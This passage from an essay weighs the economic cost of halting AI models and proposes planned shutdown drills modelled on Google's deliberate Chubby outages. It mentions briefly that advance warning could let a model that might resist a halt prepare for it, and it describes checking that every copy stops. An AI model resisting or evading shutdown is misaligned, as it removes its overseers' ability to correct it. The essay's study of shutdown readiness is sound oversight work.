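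*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The criticism partly applies here, because a long halt would interrupt that progress and might give companies a reason to keep training people. But this would help only if the halt came while enough people could still do the work and teach it.

### Postponement, adaptation and rivals

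One reply to the worried argument is that people postpone work instead of losing it. Wu's study of trading programs supports this, since releases rebounded on the third day after an outage. But postponement works much less well in a long halt. Suppose an office has to write 10 reports a day and can write 12 with a model but only 6 without it. An outage of half a working day leaves the office two reports behind, and it catches up a day after the model returns. A halt of four working weeks leaves it 80 reports behind, and catching up takes another eight weeks, by which time reports with a deadline may be worthless.

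People also adapt. If the same office learns to write eight reports a day after the first week, it ends the four weeks 50 reports behind instead of 80. Multiplying the loss from an afternoon's outage by the length of a halt leaves out this improvement and may greatly exaggerate the total. No study of an outage can measure the improvement, because outages end before people have had time to change how they work.

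When one model is unavailable, its users may switch to a rival or to another model from the same company, as most users of Fable 5 presumably did with Opus 4.8. A halt prompted by a danger common to all capable models would have to cover all of them, so users would have no capable substitute.

Rivals also need spare capacity. For example, one provider might handle 70% of all requests and two others 15% each, all with a fifth more capacity than they normally use. If one of the small providers stops, the other two can take all of its work. If the large one stops, its rivals can take less than a tenth of its requests. Halting a dominant provider could therefore feel to many users like halting the whole industry.

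Downloadable models would be a partial exception. People who already had the weights and the machines to run them could keep working through a halt of every hosted service. Their copies would leave the halt incomplete but make it easier for them to bear. A government that also managed to stop the use of those copies would achieve a more complete halt but cause more disruption.

Even a very high cost doesn't show that nobody would order a halt, because the decision also depends on the danger. Let C be the cost of the halt, D the damage it would prevent if the danger is real, and p the probability that it is real. On this simple view, a halt is worthwhile if

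p × D > C

If D is 1,000 and C is 1, a government should act when p exceeds 0.1%. If growing reliance raises C to 100, the threshold becomes 10%. Officials would then want much stronger evidence before acting, and might wait until harm had begun. The worry about reliance is easier to defend in this form than as a claim that a long halt would be impossible. The Fable 5 order fits this version reasonably well, since the government acted on disputed evidence when the model was only three days old.

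### Changing one thing at a time

A thought experiment with invented figures can separate the effects of how long a halt lasts, how many providers it affects and how much warning users get. A shop receives 1,000 questions over an eight-hour day. An AI agent answers most of them, and five employees can each answer 50 a day, so without the agent 750 questions a day go unanswered. The shop has no automatic failover and needs two days to set up another provider's model. If no other model is available, it needs two weeks to hire and train 15 temporary workers.

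| What stops | Length | Warning | Questions not answered on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 4 hours | None | 375 |
| One provider | 4 weeks | None | 1,500 |
| All providers | 4 hours | None | 375 |
| One provider | 4 hours | One week | 0 |
| All providers | 4 weeks | None | 10,500 |
| All providers | 4 weeks | One week | 5,250 |

Losing every provider for four hours is no worse for this shop than losing one, because it could not have switched in time, though a shop with automatic failover would see a large difference. Over four weeks, losing every provider is seven times as bad for this shop as losing one. The effects of an outage's length and of losing rival providers therefore can't be added together, and measuring each separately would underestimate their combined harm.

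Most of the outages described so far resemble the first row. Part of the morning of 3 September 2026 resembles the third row, although some models kept working. Italy's block and the Fable 5 suspension resemble the second row, since each lasted roughly three or four weeks and affected one provider or model. None of the evidence resembles the last two rows, which matter most to the worried argument.

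An industry-wide halt could be worse than the table suggests. One shop can hire 15 people in two weeks, but there might not be enough workers if every shop tried to do so at once. The halt could also be easier in some ways, because customers who knew about it might ask fewer questions, and shops could publish answers to the common ones.

A week's warning halves the loss in the longest case, because the shop can start hiring earlier. But the warning would also give people time to copy weights or move dangerous work elsewhere. If the model might resist, the warning could give it time to prepare. So an operator may have to choose between a halt that users can tolerate and one that is likely to work.

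### Planned stops as a better test

Google has deliberately stopped one of its internal services, Chubby, to find out who depended on it. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes how Chubby stores small amounts of data and helps programs on many machines agree on which of them may do a particular job. By 2006, several installations were each handling tens of thousands of programs at once.

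The worldwide version of Chubby failed so seldom that other teams at Google built services on the assumption that it never would. When it did fail, their services failed too, and the public often noticed. Google's engineers responded by taking Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when a real failure had not already pushed its availability below target. Teams that add an unreasonable dependency on Chubby now find out soon after.

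Google's *Service Level Objectives* recommends occasional planned outages for services that exceed their promised reliability, because users come to depend on the reliability they actually get. It also suggests slowing or limiting some requests. A 99.99% availability target, for example, would allow about 13 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter. If Chubby, Google's lock service, had failed for only two minutes, a planned outage could use the other 11.

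Planned outages don't find every weakness. Tech Monitor reported on a Google Cloud outage that Google traced to a failure in its Chubby system. New virtual machines could not get network addresses. Existing ones should have been safe, but the failure triggered a separate software bug. The part that failed may not have been the worldwide version of Chubby, which is the one Google takes down on purpose, so the incident is only weak evidence against planned outages. Still, a short rehearsal can easily miss a fault that appears only after an unusual sequence of events.

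An AI developer could run a similar test by choosing one model, asking every cloud company that hosts it to stop serving it for ten minutes, and sending requests through every known route to see which copies still answered. It could also check whether its research clusters had stopped running the model. This would test whether the developer can reach all the copies it controls, including those that an accidental fault in its public service would probably miss. The developer could keep the model halted on a test cluster for a few more hours to see whether any automatic system tried to reload it.

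The same test could measure how much customers depend on the model. If the developer randomly chose which customers lost access, and for how long, researchers could compare them with customers who kept it. They could use request records to see who switched to another model and how quickly. Random timing would also rule out heavy demand as the cause of the stop. However, customers who lost access might send work to others who still had it, which could distort the comparison.

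Google could tell its own teams to fix their services, but an AI company's customers pay for access and might leave. A developer could write a few planned outages into its contracts, or pay volunteers to go without access. Paying volunteers could run into the same problem METR had, because the people who most need AI may refuse. Zhao and colleagues' two-week experiment came closer to halting all providers than any outage has, because it also blocked rival assistants, but everyone around its participants could still use AI.

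Exempting customers from the test would create a similar difficulty. A responsible developer would exempt a hospital that used the model to check prescriptions, at least until the hospital had a tested alternative. But if the developer exempted every customer who said a stop would be dangerous, the test would leave out the people whose dependence most affects whether a long halt is bearable. The developer could instead begin with a rehearsal in which the hospital's staff switch to their backup while the model stays available.
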